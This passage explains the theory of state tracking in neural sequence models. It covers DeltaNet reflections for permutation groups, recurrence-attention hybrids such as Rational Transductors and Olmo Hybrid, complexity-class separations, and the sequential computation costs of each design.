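The product of two reflections is a rotation, which is enough to count modulo any number. A permutation that moves $k$ objects is a product of at most $k-1$ swaps, and each swap is a reflection, so four reflections per symbol are enough for any permutation of five objects. With enough reflections per symbol, one layer can implement any DFA whose monoid is a group. Several layers can implement every DFA, by the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, although the proof may need as many as $2^m$ layers for $m$ states. Unrestricted matrices would need only one layer, but products of the restricted matrices can't make the hidden vector grow without limit. DeltaProduct, a later design by Siems and colleagues, applies several such factors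 for each token. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of factors.

In experiments on S5, performance depended closely on the number of reflections available per permutation. When every input permutation was a swap or the identity, a single DeltaNet layer with the extended range learned the task fully. With arbitrary permutations, every model failed before length 30, even though the training sequences had 32 permutations. Spreading each permutation over four tokens gave DeltaNet four reflections per permutation, and with five layers it worked up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. Mamba did poorly in every version.

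The change made little difference to ordinary language modelling. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably with the extended range. DeltaNet improved on text containing code and mathematics, but its loss on general text was very slightly worse.

### Combining recurrence with attention

Hybrid models contain both linear recurrent layers and attention. A linear recurrent layer's hidden vector has a fixed size, so it cannot store an arbitrarily long text for later lookup. Attention can look up any earlier position but has trouble tracking state.

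*Rational Transductors* adds a small weighted automaton to a transformer. The automaton reads only the input symbols and typically has 4 to 32 states. The model adds a learned projection of the automaton's hidden vector to the input of every transformer layer. Since a weighted automaton can simulate any DFA, the hybrid can recognise any regular language, using the same weights for inputs of every length.

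The hybrid recognises PARITY, which is outside AC0 and therefore beyond transformers with unique hard attention. It also solves the S5 word problem, so it recognises a language outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ. Its separation from softmax transformers depends on this same conjecture, as before. The upper bound is PNC1, a class between NC1 and L that corresponds to arithmetic circuits of logarithmic depth, and it falls to NC1 if the numbers have finite precision. Solving an NC1-complete problem doesn't show that the hybrid recognises all of NC1, because Barrington's translation rereads the input many times and the automaton reads it only once.

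Olmo Hybrid is a 7-billion-parameter language model that replaces most attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet with an additional factor that lets the whole state fade. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) reports that the work behind Olmo Hybrid proves that the combination can solve a problem neither kind of layer can solve alone, assuming log precision, average hard attention and no chain of thought. The attention half of the proof relies on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory. Such expressive power does not guarantee good state tracking after training on ordinary text. In the StateBench tests, a hybrid version of Olmo 3 was still at chance on the general problems.

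Steifer proves a separation without any conjecture, by assuming constant precision. The input is a bit string followed by an index $j$, and the answer is the exclusive or of bit $j$ and the parity of the whole string. For 1011 and $j = 2$, the bit is 0 and the parity is 1, so the answer is 1. The three kinds of model compare as follows:

- A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers needs no chain of thought. The recurrent layer tracks the parity, and attention retrieves the bit.
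- Attention alone needs a chain whose length is at least some fixed power of the input length. A circuit can try all possible contents of a short chain in parallel, as in the proof for logarithmic steps, so a shorter chain would give a smaller constant-depth circuit for PARITY than Håstad's bound allows.
- Gated DeltaNet alone needs a state of at least $n-1$ bits, because the index arrives after the string. If the state is smaller, no chain of thought can help, since the layer has already lost the bits it would need.

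The design follows Qwen3-Next, a 48-layer open model that alternates the two kinds of layer. Its recurrent layers have no negative eigenvalues, so Steifer writes every bit of the string twice; one copy would be enough with negative eigenvalues. The exact result also depends on rounding, since Steifer allows a few internal sums to use more bits than the stored numbers.

### The cost in parallel speed

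Each way of restoring recurrence makes some of the computation sequential. For 24 layers and a string of 1,024 symbols, and ignoring constant factors, the longest chain of dependent operations compares roughly like this:

| Model | Formula | Sequential rounds | Can solve the S5 word problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformer | $L$ | 24 | not unless TC0 = NC1 |
| *Rational Transductors* | $L + \log_2 n$ | 34 | yes |
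| stacked linear layers with full matrices | $L\log_2 n$ | 240 | yes |
| recurrent network with non-linear updates | $L + n$ | 1,048 | yes |
| transformer that writes one state per symbol | $Ln$ | 24,576 | yes |

The model in *Rational Transductors* does well because its automaton depends only on the input, so one scan serves all the layers. In a stack of linear recurrent layers, each scan has to wait for the layer below, but the upper layers can update their states according to what the lower layers have computed. A scan with full matrices multiplies them together instead of applying each one to a vector. Each multiplication takes about $d^3$ operations for $d$ states, which is why the automaton is kept small.

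Stacks of diagonal layers usually run a scan too, so in practice they take the same $L\log_2 n$ rounds, but they still compute only functions in TC0. Their advantage over attention is that the memory and time for each new token stay constant as the text grows.

A chain of thought requires the most sequential computation of the methods in the table, but it needs no change to the architecture. If the training data already contain the chain, the transformer can train on all the chain's tokens in parallel, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The computation becomes sequential when the model has to generate the chain itself.
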